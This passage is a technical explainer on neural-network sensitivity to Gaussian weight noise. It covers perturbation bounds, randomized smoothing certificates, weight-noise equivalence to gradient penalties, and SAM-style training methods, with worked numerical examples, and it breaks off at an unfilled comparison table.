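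The theorem doesn't imply that wide networks respond almost linearly to Gaussian weight noise. In the one-layer example, noise with a fixed σ has length about σ√n, so it leaves a ball of any fixed radius once the network is wide enough. The variance of the second-order term also doesn't shrink with width, because it depends on ‖H‖_F, and the Hessian has n diagonal entries with squares of order 1/n. The term's mean depends on the trace, a sum of n terms of order 1/√n with random signs, which typically doesn't shrink either.

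The ratio of the second-order term to the first-order term is therefore proportional to σ and doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. For 1% noise, the ratio is small because the noise is small. Widening the network does reduce the ratio if the total length of the noise stays fixed, because σ must then fall as 1/√n.

### Following the error through the layers

Bounding the error layer by layer can give a guarantee for larger disturbances. The spectral norm ‖W‖₂ is the largest factor by which a matrix W can scale a vector's length. If a layer's weights change from W to W + U, the error in its output is at most ‖W + U‖₂ times the error in its input, plus ‖U‖₂ times the length of its original input. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the bound still holds after the ReLU and can be used to bound the input error of the next layer.

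Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, combine these steps for a ReLU network with D layers and no biases. If every input has length at most B, and each disturbance satisfies ‖Uᵢ‖₂ ≤ ‖Wᵢ‖₂/D, then the vector of outputs moves by at most

eB (Πᵢ‖Wᵢ‖₂) Σᵢ ‖Uᵢ‖₂/‖Wᵢ‖₂.

The factor e ≈ 2.72 comes from (1 + 1/D)^D, which limits how much the disturbances can enlarge the product of the norms. The bound holds for every input at once and uses no Taylor expansion, but the disturbances must still meet the size condition.

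For Gaussian noise, the spectral norm of Uᵢ is much smaller than the length of Uᵢ as a vector. A 1,000 × 1,000 noise matrix has length about 1,000σ but spectral norm only about 63σ. Neyshabur and colleagues use a general tail inequality, which for ten such layers gives a limit of 146σ that holds for all of them with probability at least one half. Their purpose was to bound a network's error on new data, and for that they needed the σ at which noise moves no output by more than a quarter of a margin γ, again with probability at least one half. When all layers have spectral norm β and width n, their calculation gives

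σ = γ/(42DBβ^(D−1)√(n ln(4nD))).

The power of β makes the allowed σ very small in deep networks. Consider a newly initialized ReLU network with ten layers of width 1,000 and independent normal weights of variance 2/1,000, a common choice. Each ReLU layer preserves the length of a typical input, but its weight matrix has a spectral norm of about 2.83. The product of ten such norms is about 33,000. Even for a margin γ as large as B, the formula allows σ of only 2 × 10⁻⁹, or about 0.000005% of the weights' standard deviation of 0.045. By comparison, the first-order estimate predicts that 1% noise in all layers changes the output by about 3% of its length.

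The product grows so fast because it assumes the worst case in every layer. That case occurs only if each layer's output points in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most, and the ReLUs let that vector through. Nagarajan observes that the spectral norms of weight matrices in practice can be as large as 2 or 3, so such bounds grow like 2^D, although the layers interact far less adversely on most inputs. The product is still a standard tool. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, use it in a bound for classifiers with noise in both weights and inputs. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes extensions to adversarial settings and to graph neural networks, and questions whether theories of generalization need such a perturbation bound.

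In the worst-case margin bounds of Tsai and colleagues, let a be the most that any weight can move. If z is the vector entering the last layer, changing only that layer's weights can reduce the margin between two classes by at most 2a‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of z. An adversary can reach this limit by lowering every weight into one class's score and raising every weight into the other's. For an earlier layer, the bound is a times three factors:

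- the sum of the absolute values entering the disturbed layer;
- for each hidden layer after it, the largest total absolute weight into any one unit;
- the sum of the absolute differences between the last-layer weights of the two classes.

When all layers change, the bound adds one term per layer and calculates the values entering each layer as if the adversary had already enlarged the earlier weights. Using the actual values at a given input keeps the layers before the disturbed one out of the product. Each later layer still contributes a factor, the largest total absolute weight into a unit, which is larger than the spectral norm. In the newly initialized network above, this factor is about 38, compared with a spectral norm of 2.83. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that the error grows rapidly through the layers, so their method can work only for small perturbations.

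Nagarajan avoids the product by measuring how the layers interact at a particular input. The method adds noise to one layer at a time, starting with the layer closest to the input. If no ReLU switches, the output is linear in the newest layer's noise, so the additional change is exactly normal given the noise already in the earlier layers. Its standard deviation is σ times the square root of the newest layer's weight share, calculated using that layer's input after the earlier noise has changed it.

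For the small network, this method gives the sum of the first-order and second-order variances from the Taylor expansion. Noise in w and b changes the output with variance 3.2σ². Noise in v and c then adds variance σ²(u² + 1), where u is the hidden unit's value with the noise in w and b included. The average of u² is 6.25 + 5σ², so the total variance is 10.45σ² + 5σ⁴.

For a single output, the resulting bound is

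σ√(2 ln(2Dn/δ)) Σₗ ‖sₗ‖(‖hₗ‖ + αₗ).

Here hₗ is the vector entering layer l, sₗ is the backpropagated signal at that layer, αₗ is an allowance for noise in earlier layers making hₗ longer, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. Without the allowances, each term of the sum is the square root of the contribution that layer's weights make to ‖∇f‖². The bound adds these square roots, whereas the first-order standard deviation adds the contributions before taking the square root. With ten equal layers of width 1,000 and δ = 1%, the bound is about 17 first-order standard deviations. This ratio grows only like the square root of the depth times a logarithmic factor, rather than exponentially.

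The weak point is the requirement that no ReLU switch. If 1% noise switches about 0.3% of units, then about 30 units in a network with 10,000 hidden units will switch on a single input, so the condition will almost never hold. Nagarajan calls it unrealistic to assume that the value before each ReLU is sufficiently large. The resulting bound on error for new data is inversely proportional to the smallest such value, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. Earlier analyses that Nagarajan cites allow a small proportion of units to switch, but their guarantees apply to a compressed network or one with random weights, not the original network.

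Some units are so far below zero that no small disturbance can switch them on. Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, remove such units from the calculation, which leaves smaller matrices with smaller norms. In a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits, at most half the units in each layer were active for any test image. For changes in the input, their bounds were typically two to three times tighter than the usual product, and they derive corresponding bounds for changes in the parameters. This improvement is small when the product overestimates the effect by a factor of thousands.

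### Averaging the score over the noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the architecture at all. Let S(θ) be any score between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of test questions that a model answers correctly. The smoothed score

S̄(θ) = E[S(θ + ε)]

is its average over Gaussian weight noise. S can jump abruptly as the weights change, but S̄ can't. Moving θ slightly moves the center of the normal distribution from which the noisy weights come, and the old and new distributions overlap almost completely.

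We can bound the slope of the smoothed score S̄ by differentiating the normal density instead of the network. Its derivative along any unit vector u is E[S(θ + ε)(u·ε)]/σ². Since S lies between 0 and 1, this is at most E[max(u·ε, 0)]/σ², which equals 1/(√(2π)σ). A change Δθ in the parameters can therefore lower the smoothed score by at most about 0.4‖Δθ‖/σ.

A sharper bound uses the smoothed score p at the starting point:

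S̄(θ + Δθ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δθ‖/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution function Φ. The worst possible score function is 1 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to Δθ and 0 on the other. For that function the bound is exact. The smoothed score stays above one half as long as ‖Δθ‖ is below the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

The method began with noise added to inputs. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that class probabilities alone can't certify any region that extends beyond the ball of certified radius. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (2022), Bansal, Chiang and colleagues added the noise to the weights instead, to let a model's owner prove ownership by showing that the model gives certain images the deliberately odd labels it learned in training. The owner tests many noisy copies and takes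 their median accuracy on these images. If a thief moves the parameters a distance of less than σ, the new median can't fall below the 16th percentile of the original noisy accuracies. If the distance is less than 2σ, it can't fall below the 2.3rd percentile.

Bansal and colleagues applied this to ResNet-18, while an earlier exact method had handled only a network with 150 hidden units. To make the watermark survive the noise, they trained on the special images while raising σ from 0 to 1 and averaged the gradient over 100 noise draws. They admit that an attacker limited only by how far the parameters can move isn't fully realistic. But in their experiments, stronger attacks, such as longer training or a higher learning rate, moved the parameters farther and removed the watermark faster.

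Chen and colleagues apply the same bounds to language models, to limit how much any fine-tuning can damage an ability. In their example, the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with roughly seven billion parameters, averages at least 0.9 under noise with σ = 0.003. They describe the guarantee as loose. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, their theorem guarantees that the smoothed score stays above one half only if fine-tuning moves the parameters a distance of less than 1.28 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0038, a figure calculated here rather than taken from their paper. The simpler slope bound gives 0.0030.

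In a model with seven billion parameters, Gaussian noise with the same σ has length about 250, some 65,000 times the certified radius. Ordinary training steps are also too long to be certified. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, changes each weight by about the learning rate in its first step, so with a learning rate of 0.00001 that step has length about 0.84, more than 200 times the radius. To certify a change of length 1, the model would have to keep its average score of 0.9 under noise with σ = 0.78.

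A better proof wouldn't remove this gap without more information about the model. If a classifier's margin m is linear in the parameters, the earlier formula for flipped decisions gives p = Φ(m/(σ‖∇m‖)). The certified radius is then m/‖∇m‖, which is exactly the distance at which the decision can first flip. In the four-parameter network with threshold 1.8, the certified radius is 0.093, and a step directly against the gradient reaches the threshold at a distance of 0.095. The radius is tiny compared with the typical noise length because it has to cover the worst direction. Their ratio is Φ⁻¹(p)/√d, so for a given p it falls as models grow.

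The radius grows slowly as the score under noise, p, increases. A p of 0.999999 would extend the radius to 4.8σ, but p has to be estimated from repeated tests. If a model answered correctly in all of 10,000 independent draws, one could conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ.

The guarantee also applies to the smoothed score, not to the fine-tuned model without noise. Chen and colleagues therefore propose answering with a noisy copy of the model. They argue that one draw of noise is enough in practice, citing a theorem that a single copy's score stays close to the average. The theorem requires a limit on how fast S changes with the weights. A benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong has no such limit, because its score jumps whenever an answer flips. Drawing fresh noise for every question avoids the problem, because the expected score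 is then exactly S̄, but it requires generating billions of random numbers for each answer.

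## Why should penalising gradient norms lead training to noise-insensitive weights?

All of these bounds take the trained network as given, but training can also favour parameters with small output gradients. For squared error, averaging the loss over small Gaussian weight noise adds σ²‖∇f‖², plus a term that often vanishes once the network fits its data. Penalising the output gradient therefore approximates training with weight noise.

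### What noise adds to the squared error

Take one example with target y, and let r = f(x; θ) − y be the error without noise. With noise, the Taylor expansion turns the error into

r + ∇f·ε + ½εᵀ(∇²f)ε + …,

where ∇²f is the Hessian of the output. Squaring this and averaging over the noise leaves only a few terms. The product 2r∇f·ε averages to zero because ε has mean zero. The square (∇f·ε)² averages to σ²‖∇f‖², the variance of the first-order estimate. The product of 2r with the second-order term averages to σ²r tr(∇²f), because the second-order term has mean ½σ² tr(∇²f). Products with three factors of ε average to zero by symmetry, and those with four are of order σ⁴. The result is

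E[(f(x; θ + ε) − y)²] = r² + σ²‖∇f‖² + σ²r tr(∇²f) + O(σ⁴).

Without the curvature term σ²r tr(∇²f), this is the original loss plus a gradient-norm penalty with coefficient σ².

In the two-weight network f = θ₁θ₂x, with x = 1 and a target of 6, every pair of weights whose product is 6 fits perfectly, so the loss is the same for all of them. The squared gradient length, θ₁² + θ₂², is 37 at (1, 6), 13 at (2, 3), and smallest, at 12, when both weights equal √6 ≈ 2.45. The penalty therefore favors this balanced pair, which is the least sensitive to noise of all the perfect fits. The penalty also reduces accuracy slightly. With σ = 0.1, the penalized loss is lowest at an output of 5.99 instead of 6, because slightly smaller weights have a shorter gradient.

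In this network the penalty happens to equal weight decay, the common penalty on the squared length of the weights. The two differ in deeper networks such as f = θ₁θ₂θ₃, where each entry of the gradient is a product of two weights.

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a chapter of their textbook, state the equivalence without the curvature term. They conclude that weight noise pushes training toward "minima surrounded by flat regions". They also note that it has no such effect in linear regression, where the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input, so every setting of the weights is equally sensitive to noise and the penalty is constant.

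Murray and Edwards derived both terms for relative noise before the textbook was published, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory* (1992). With relative noise, each squared derivative is multiplied by the square of its weight. They then trained small networks with up to 40% noise, using 35 networks per noise level. When they removed weights at random, the networks trained with noise lost accuracy more gradually than those trained without it. Murray and Edwards acknowledge that the expansion isn't quantitatively valid at 40% noise, so the experiment is better evidence for training with noise than for the formula.

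In *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, An (1996) analyzed noise in inputs, outputs and weights, and concluded that weight noise encourages the output to be a smooth function of the weights. In An's simulations, weight noise improved performance on new data for a classification problem but not for a regression problem. This doesn't contradict the argument above, which is about tolerance of noise rather than better accuracy on new data.

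### When the curvature term can be ignored

The curvature term can have either sign. Suppose a network uses the same weight twice, so that f = w²x, with w = 2 and x = 1. The output is 4, its gradient is 4 and its second derivative is 2, which gives an average squared error of

r² + 16σ² + 2rσ² + 3σ⁴.

If the target is 14, then r = −10, and a small amount of noise lowers the average loss by about 4σ². The noise raises the average output by σ², toward the target, which reduces the loss by more than the added variance increases it. A penalty on the output gradient does not capture this effect. Murray and Edwards considered the effect useful early in training, when errors are large, because it can favor weights that have a higher loss now but are close to better ones.

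Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, noted that an objective that explicitly includes the same curvature term may have no lower bound, which makes it unsuitable for training. Bishop studied noise in the inputs, so the derivatives are with respect to x, but the algebra is the same. The argument for dropping the term is that it is small near the minimum. Without noise, the squared error is smallest when the output equals the average target for each input. Small noise moves this minimum by an amount of order σ², so the average error at a given input is also of order σ². The curvature term multiplies this error by another σ², so it is of order σ⁴.

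Individual errors can remain large in Bishop's argument. If half the examples with a certain input have target 5 and half have target 7, a network that outputs 6 makes errors of 1 and −1, and their curvature terms cancel. The argument requires a large data set and a network flexible enough to output the average target. In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) drop the term under a stronger assumption, interpolation, in which every error is zero. Both arguments apply to the end of training, so neither justifies dropping the term while the network is still learning.

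The curvature term is also small if the output is nearly linear in the weights. *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) gives one bound that covers both small errors and small curvature. If the loss is ½Σrᵢ², where the rᵢ are the errors, and no output's Hessian has an eigenvalue above M in absolute value, then leaving out the curvature term changes the loss Hessian by at most MΣ|rᵢ| in spectral norm.

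This bound is weaker for Gaussian noise because the noise's average effect depends on the trace of ∇²f, a sum of d eigenvalues, and the corresponding bound on the trace is d times larger. In the wide one-layer networks that Liu and colleagues analyzed, M shrinks with width but the trace typically doesn't, so width alone doesn't make the curvature term negligible.

The penalty also has less effect when the output is nearly linear in the weights. The gradient of ‖∇f‖² with respect to the weights is 2(∇²f)∇f, whose length is at most 2M‖∇f‖, where M bounds the spectral norm of ∇²f. The closer the output is to linear, the less its sensitivity to noise can change when the penalty moves the weights a given distance. In linear regression ∇²f is zero, so the penalty doesn't move the weights at all.

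ReLU networks can have a similar problem when noise pushes units across their kinks, even though their tr(∇²f) is usually zero. In the four-parameter network with b = −1.95, these crossings raised the average output by 0.019 at σ = 0.05. If the error r is 0.5, this shift adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.019 = 0.019 to the average squared error, nearly twice the gradient penalty of 0.0105.

### Splitting the loss Hessian

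The same reasoning works for any smooth loss ℓ(z, y) that depends on a vector of outputs z. Averaging over the noise adds ½σ² times the trace of the loss Hessian, which the chain rule splits into

∇²ℓ = JᵀH_zJ + Σₖ (∂ℓ/∂zₖ)∇²zₖ.

J is again the Jacobian of the outputs, and H_z is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The Gauss–Newton part, JᵀH_zJ, uses only first derivatives of the network and would be the whole Hessian if the outputs were linear in the parameters. The error-weighted part contains the curvature of the outputs and vanishes at a perfect fit, where every ∂ℓ/∂zₖ is zero. For the squared error of a single output, H_z = 2, the trace of the Gauss–Newton part gives the gradient penalty, and the trace of the error-weighted part gives the curvature term.

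Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization*, call the error-weighted part of the Hessian the Nonlinear Modeling Error matrix. Researchers often leave it out because it is zero when the network fits the training data exactly, but Dauphin and colleagues found that including or removing it changed the results of training modern image classifiers.

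Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right class. With two classes, p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score of the right class minus that of the other. The traces are then

p(1 − p)‖∇m‖² for the Gauss–Newton part, and −(1 − p)tr(∇²m) for the error-weighted part.

As the network becomes confident and p approaches 1, the error and the Gauss–Newton factor p(1 − p) both shrink in proportion to 1 − p. Fitting the training labels well therefore doesn't make the error-weighted part small compared with the Gauss–Newton part, although it does for squared error. Bishop's averaging argument still works if the labels themselves are uncertain and p matches their frequencies, because the errors then cancel while p(1 − p) stays well above zero.

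The factor p(1 − p) also makes the noise penalty depend on how confident the classifier is. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so the same gradient is penalized about 250 times less on the confident example. This is reasonable if the aim is a low loss, because a small change in a large margin barely affects the loss, but the scores can still change a lot. For a classifier, training with weight noise therefore isn't equivalent to a uniform penalty on the output gradients, even without the error-weighted part.

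Dauphin and colleagues compute the Gauss–Newton trace without forming the full Jacobian. They draw a label from the network's own predicted probabilities, compute the loss gradient for that label and square its length. In the two-class case, the squared length is (1 − p)²‖∇m‖² with probability p and p²‖∇m‖² with probability 1 − p, so its average is p(1 − p)‖∇m‖².

*Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (2020) penalises this average, the trace of the Fisher information matrix. In its experiments, the penalty disproportionately affected the gradients of examples with wrong labels, and the network learned those labels more slowly. One reason is that the penalty acts most strongly where the network is unsure, and the network is often unsure about examples whose random labels it hasn't memorised.

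### A limit on the gradient instead of a penalty

A designer who wants a network to withstand a known amount of noise could minimize the training loss subject to ‖∇f‖ ≤ c. The advantage of a limit is that it translates directly into a noise level. If c limits the gradient of a decision's margin m, then to first order the decision survives with probability at least 99% as long as

σ ≤ m/(2.33c),

because a normal variable falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time. In the four-parameter network with threshold 1.8, the margin is 0.3 and the gradient has length 3.23, so σ can be as large as 0.040. Halving the gradient at the same margin would double the tolerated noise.

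If c instead limits the gradient of each score separately, the margin's gradient can have a norm of up to 2c, so the tolerated σ is halved. Replacing 2.33 with 4.75 and setting m to the smallest margin is enough to keep 10,000 decisions all unchanged under the same draw of noise with probability 99%.

Lagrange multipliers connect the limit to a penalty. The constrained problem has the objective

L(θ) + λ(‖∇f‖² − c²), with λ ≥ 0.

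For a fixed multiplier λ, the term λc² doesn't depend on θ, so minimizing this objective is the same as minimizing the loss plus λ‖∇f‖². At a constrained minimum, under standard conditions, either ‖∇f‖ < c and λ = 0, or ‖∇f‖ = c and λ takes the value at which the gradients of the loss and the penalty λ‖∇f‖² with respect to θ cancel.

In the two-weight network with target 6, setting c² = 15 allows perfect fits such as (2, 3). The multiplier is then zero, and the limit doesn't favour any of the perfect fits it allows. If c² = 10, no perfect fit is possible. The best output is 5, with both weights equal to √5, and the multiplier is 1. Weight noise corresponds to λ = σ², so training would need noise with σ = 1 to produce this solution. Noise with σ = 0.1 gives λ = 0.01 and a squared gradient length of 11.98, barely below 12, the smallest value for a perfect fit.

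The limit a penalty enforces therefore depends on the loss as well as the coefficient, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out for penalties on the size of the weights. To enforce a chosen limit, one can raise λ while the gradient is longer than the limit and lower it while the gradient is shorter. Goodfellow and colleagues also describe projection, which takes an ordinary training step and then moves the parameters to the nearest point within the limit. Projection is easy when the limit is on the length of the weight vector, because the vector only has to be shrunk. It is much harder when the limit is on an output gradient, which depends on all the layers and differs from input to input.

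Limiting the gradient norm at each training input separately would require a multiplier for each input. The usual penalty averages ‖∇f‖² over the inputs and uses one coefficient, which corresponds to a limit on the average. If that average is at most c², up to 1% of the inputs can still have gradients longer than 10c, and the 99% formula above may fail for them.

### The loss gradient is a different quantity

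Many training methods penalize the loss gradient instead of the output gradient. By the chain rule, the loss gradient for one example is Jᵀ∇_zℓ, the transposed Jacobian times the error signal. It can vanish because the error signal is zero, however large the Jacobian. For squared error with one output,

∇ℓ = 2r∇f, so ‖∇ℓ‖² = 4r²‖∇f‖².

The following table compares four perfect fits of the two-weight network to a target of 6, with σ = 0.1.

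| Weights | Length of loss gradient | Length of output gradient | Standard deviation of output under noise | Average loss under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.45, 2.45) | 0 | 3.46 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| (2, 3) | 0 | 3.61 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| (1, 6) | 0 | 6.08 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| (0.1, 60) | 0 | 60 | 6.0 | 36 |

A penalty on the loss gradient doesn't distinguish between these networks. With coefficient λ, the penalized loss is r²(1 + 4λ‖∇f‖²), which is zero for every perfect fit. The penalty may influence which fit training reaches, because it acts while the error is nonzero, but it has no effect once the error is zero.

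Weight noise keeps moving the weights after the network fits the data perfectly. Shalova, Schlichting and Peletier (2024) prove this in *Singular-limit analysis of gradient descent with noise injection*, in the limit of small steps and small noise. Gradient descent with weight noise first approaches the set of zero-loss parameters over roughly 1/α steps, where α is the step size. It then drifts along that set toward a smaller trace of the loss Hessian, over roughly 1/(ασ²) steps. With α = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, these phases take about 100 and 10,000 steps. For squared error, the trace at a perfect fit is 2‖∇f‖², so in the example the drift leads toward the balanced weights. The randomness from training on small batches of data does not cause this drift on the same time scale.

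This long drift also limits Bishop's proposed shortcut of training without noise and then using the inverse of the loss Hessian to calculate a small correction to the weights. When the perfect fits form a curve, as they do here, the loss is constant along the curve, so the Hessian has no inverse. Even very weak noise can eventually move the weights far along the curve.

The gradient of the average training loss can vanish without a perfect fit. If two examples have the same input but targets of 5 and 7, an output of 6 gives them opposite loss gradients, which cancel in the average. With weights (2, 3), each example's loss gradient still has squared length 4 × 13 = 52. Penalising each example's gradient separately would therefore still somewhat favour a smaller output gradient, whereas penalising the gradient of the average would not.

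When the loss gradient is small, the first-order change in the loss is also small, for random noise and for any other perturbation of limited length. *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) uses this to prepare networks for rounding. Its penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's entries, which is proportional to the largest first-order increase in the loss when each weight can move by at most a fixed amount. In a test on the image classifier ResNet-18, with perturbations the size of 4-bit rounding errors, the first-order term predicted part of the rise in test loss, though imperfectly. Test loss is a favorable case for this estimate because fitting the training data doesn't force the gradient of the test loss to zero.

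Other measures based on the loss also become insensitive to examples that the network has fitted. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (2026) derives a direction in which to move the weights to lower a bound on the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian. In one trained network, correctly and confidently classified examples had almost no influence on this direction, and the paper suggests leaving them out to save computation. That may be sensible for flattening the loss, but the scores on those examples can still have large gradients.

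A penalty on the output gradient still works on such examples, and it limits changes in the outputs rather than in the loss. It does so only to first order, and only for the inputs on which training applies the penalty. A classifier can also lower the penalty by shrinking all its scores, which does not make its decisions more robust to noise.

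## How are these methods carried out, and do they do the same thing?

Most training methods use the loss gradient rather than the output gradient, because ordinary training already computes it. They differ mainly in where they evaluate it. A loss-gradient-norm penalty and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) evaluate it at a point slightly uphill from the current parameters, while random weight perturbation (RWP) and the two-point noise method evaluate it at randomly displaced points. For small perturbations, moving uphill penalizes the length of the loss gradient, whereas random noise penalizes the trace of the loss Hessian.

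### The loss-gradient-norm penalty

This method minimizes L(θ) + λ‖∇L(θ)‖. Let g = ∇L(θ) be the loss gradient, ĝ = g/‖g‖ the unit vector in the same direction, and H the loss Hessian. The gradient of the penalized loss is

g + λHĝ.

The Hessian has d² entries, far too many to store for a large network, but the formula needs only its product with one vector. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, replace this product with a difference of two gradients:

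Hĝ ≈ (∇L(θ + ρĝ) − ∇L(θ))/ρ.

Substituting this gives the direction

(1 − κ)∇L(θ) + κ∇L(θ + ρĝ), with κ = λ/ρ.

Each training step therefore goes as follows:

1. Compute the loss gradient at θ on a small batch of examples.
2. Move the parameters a distance ρ uphill along it.
3. Compute the loss gradient there, on the same batch.
4. Return to θ and take a step against the weighted average of the two gradients.

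This requires two gradient evaluations, so training takes about twice as much computation as usual. The distance ρ has to be small for the approximation to hold, but if it is too small, the two gradients become nearly equal and their difference loses precision.

The approximation is close in the two-weight network f = θ₁θ₂ with a target of 6 and squared error. At (1, 5) the output is 5 and the loss gradient is (−10, −2). With ρ = 0.102, the uphill move leads to (0.9, 4.98), where the gradient is (−15.12, −2.73). The exact formula with λ = ρ gives (−15.16, −2.84). A step against the ordinary gradient raises the first weight 5 times as much as the second, while a step against the gradient at the uphill point raises it 5.5 times as much, which brings the weights closer in size.

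### SAM as a special case

SAM starts from a different objective, the largest loss within distance ρ of the current parameters. Finding that maximum exactly is too expensive, so SAM approximates the loss as linear nearby. The worst perturbation is then ρĝ, and the update is

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ + ρĝ),

where α is the step size. This is the update of Zhao and colleagues with κ = 1, or λ = ρ. SAM uses the gradient at θ only to choose the direction of the perturbation, but it still has to compute it, so the cost is the same.

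The perturbation ρĝ depends on θ, but SAM ignores this dependence when it differentiates. The omitted term is of order ρ², so for small ρ the update still follows the gradient of L + ρ‖∇L‖. A common variant moves by ρg instead of ρĝ, so its update is approximately g + ρHg, the gradient of L + ½ρ‖∇L‖².

In SAM, one number sets both the strength of the penalty and the length of the uphill step. Zhao and colleagues separated the two and found that κ of about 0.7 or 0.8 worked best for WideResNet-28-10, an image classifier. Its error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was 3.53% with ordinary training, 2.78% with SAM and 2.52% with the tuned penalty. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, the errors were 23.64%, 23.16% and 22.87%. They tuned κ after choosing the best ρ for SAM, so part of the improvement over SAM may come from having an extra setting to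 tune.

Larger values of κ gave worse results. At κ = 2, the loss gradient fell almost to zero soon after training began, and the test error was higher. A small loss gradient does not by itself indicate a good fit. For example, the two-weight network has a loss gradient of zero at (0, 0), where it outputs 0 instead of 6.

Near a perfect fit, SAM no longer behaves like a small penalty on the gradient norm. Its perturbation has length ρ however short the gradient is, so SAM still affects training where a penalty on the squared gradient norm fades away. In the example, suppose ρ = 0.1 and the weights are very close to the perfect fit (1, 6). Depending on the sign of the tiny error, SAM evaluates the gradient on one side of the valley of perfect fits, where it is about (7.34, 1.34), or on the other, where it is about (−7.26, −1.09). If training alternates between the two sides, the average gradient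 is (0.04, 0.12), and the weights move slowly along the valley toward balance.

For one example with squared error, this drift matches a penalty of about ρ²‖∇f‖². Gaussian noise with σ = ρ adds the same penalty, although a typical noise vector is √d times as long as SAM's perturbation. With many examples, the two methods can differ. At a minimum, the worst perturbation of length ρ raises the loss by ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, whereas random noise of the same length raises it on average by ½ρ² times the mean eigenvalue.

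SAM doesn't necessarily find that worst direction. Luo, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, model its training dynamics and find a complex mixture of second- and third-order terms. In their analysis, the perturbation's alignment with the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue matters.

Batch size also changes what SAM penalizes, because SAM uses the gradient of a batch rather than of the full training loss. In the earlier case, where one input has targets 5 and 7 equally often, the full loss gradient is zero, but each example's gradient has squared length 52. For a batch of m independently drawn examples, the average squared length is 52/m, or 0.41 for a batch of 128. Smaller batches therefore keep more of the per-example penalty, which depends on the output gradient.

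### Dividing the perturbation among layers

*Layer-wise Adaptive Gradient Norm Penalizing Method for Efficient and Accurate Deep Learning* (Lee, 2024) reduces the computation SAM needs by perturbing only the few layers that had the largest gradients in the previous step. These layers are often near the output, so the backward pass for the perturbation can stop early. The gradient computed after the perturbation still covers the whole network.

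Perturbing four layers of ResNet20, a small classifier, gave 92.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.6% for the tuned penalty of Zhao and colleagues applied to all layers and 92.0% for ordinary training. Training this way processed 11% fewer images per second than ordinary training, whereas computing a full second gradient would roughly halve the speed. The difference in accuracy between perturbing four layers and perturbing all of them is within the variation between runs. Gaussian weight noise disturbs every layer, and the experiment doesn't test whether the layers left unperturbed in training tolerate it.

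Huang, Deng and Pang (2026), in *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, keep SAM's total distance ρ and its two gradient evaluations but divide the distance differently among blocks of layers. Ordinary SAM moves block b by ρ‖g_b‖/‖g‖, where g is the batch gradient and g_b is the block's part of it. Their method makes each block's distance proportional to a running average of ‖g_b‖², which is less affected by the noise of a single batch.

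Squaring also concentrates the perturbation in the blocks with the largest gradients. If two blocks always have gradients of length 3 and 1, SAM moves them by 0.95ρ and 0.32ρ, and the new rule moves them by 0.99ρ and 0.11ρ. SAM's division of the perturbation between blocks already produces the largest first-order increase in the batch loss, so only curvature or better results can justify a different division. Huang and colleagues report better accuracy on several image tasks, and describe their rule as a substitute for solving the second-order problem.

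### Random weight perturbation and the two-point method

RWP draws a fresh Gaussian vector ε at each step and updates

θ ← θ − α∇L(θ + ε).

Taking the gradient at θ + ε for a single draw of ε needs only one gradient evaluation, so it takes about as much compute as ordinary training. On average, the update follows the gradient of E[L(θ + ε)], which for small noise is L(θ) + ½σ² tr(H). A single draw can be far from this average, because the gradient at θ + ε is approximately g + Hε plus smaller terms, and the penalty's effect appears only in the smaller terms.

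Zhang, Li and Ju (2024), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, remove the large random term by using each noise vector twice, with opposite signs:

θ ← θ − (α/2)(∇L(θ + ε) + ∇L(θ − ε)).

Averaging the gradients at w + ε and w − ε cancels the terms Hε and −Hε. Averaging the losses at these two points also cancels the first-order term ∇L·ε, but leaves the second-order term ½εᵀHε. One pair takes two gradient evaluations, the same as SAM, and k pairs take 2k.

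In the two-weight network at (1, 5), noise with σ = 0.1 changes the average gradient from (−10, −2) to (−9.98, −1.90). For the draw ε = (0.1, −0.1), RWP computes (−5.98, −1.34). The opposite draw gives (−14.38, −2.54), and the two average to (−10.18, −1.94). For this draw, pairing reduces the error in the first entry from 4.0 to 0.2. The remaining error is still ten times the 0.02 that the penalty contributes there, so even the two-point method has to average over many steps.

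| Method | Points at which it computes the gradient | Evaluations per step | Penalty for small perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
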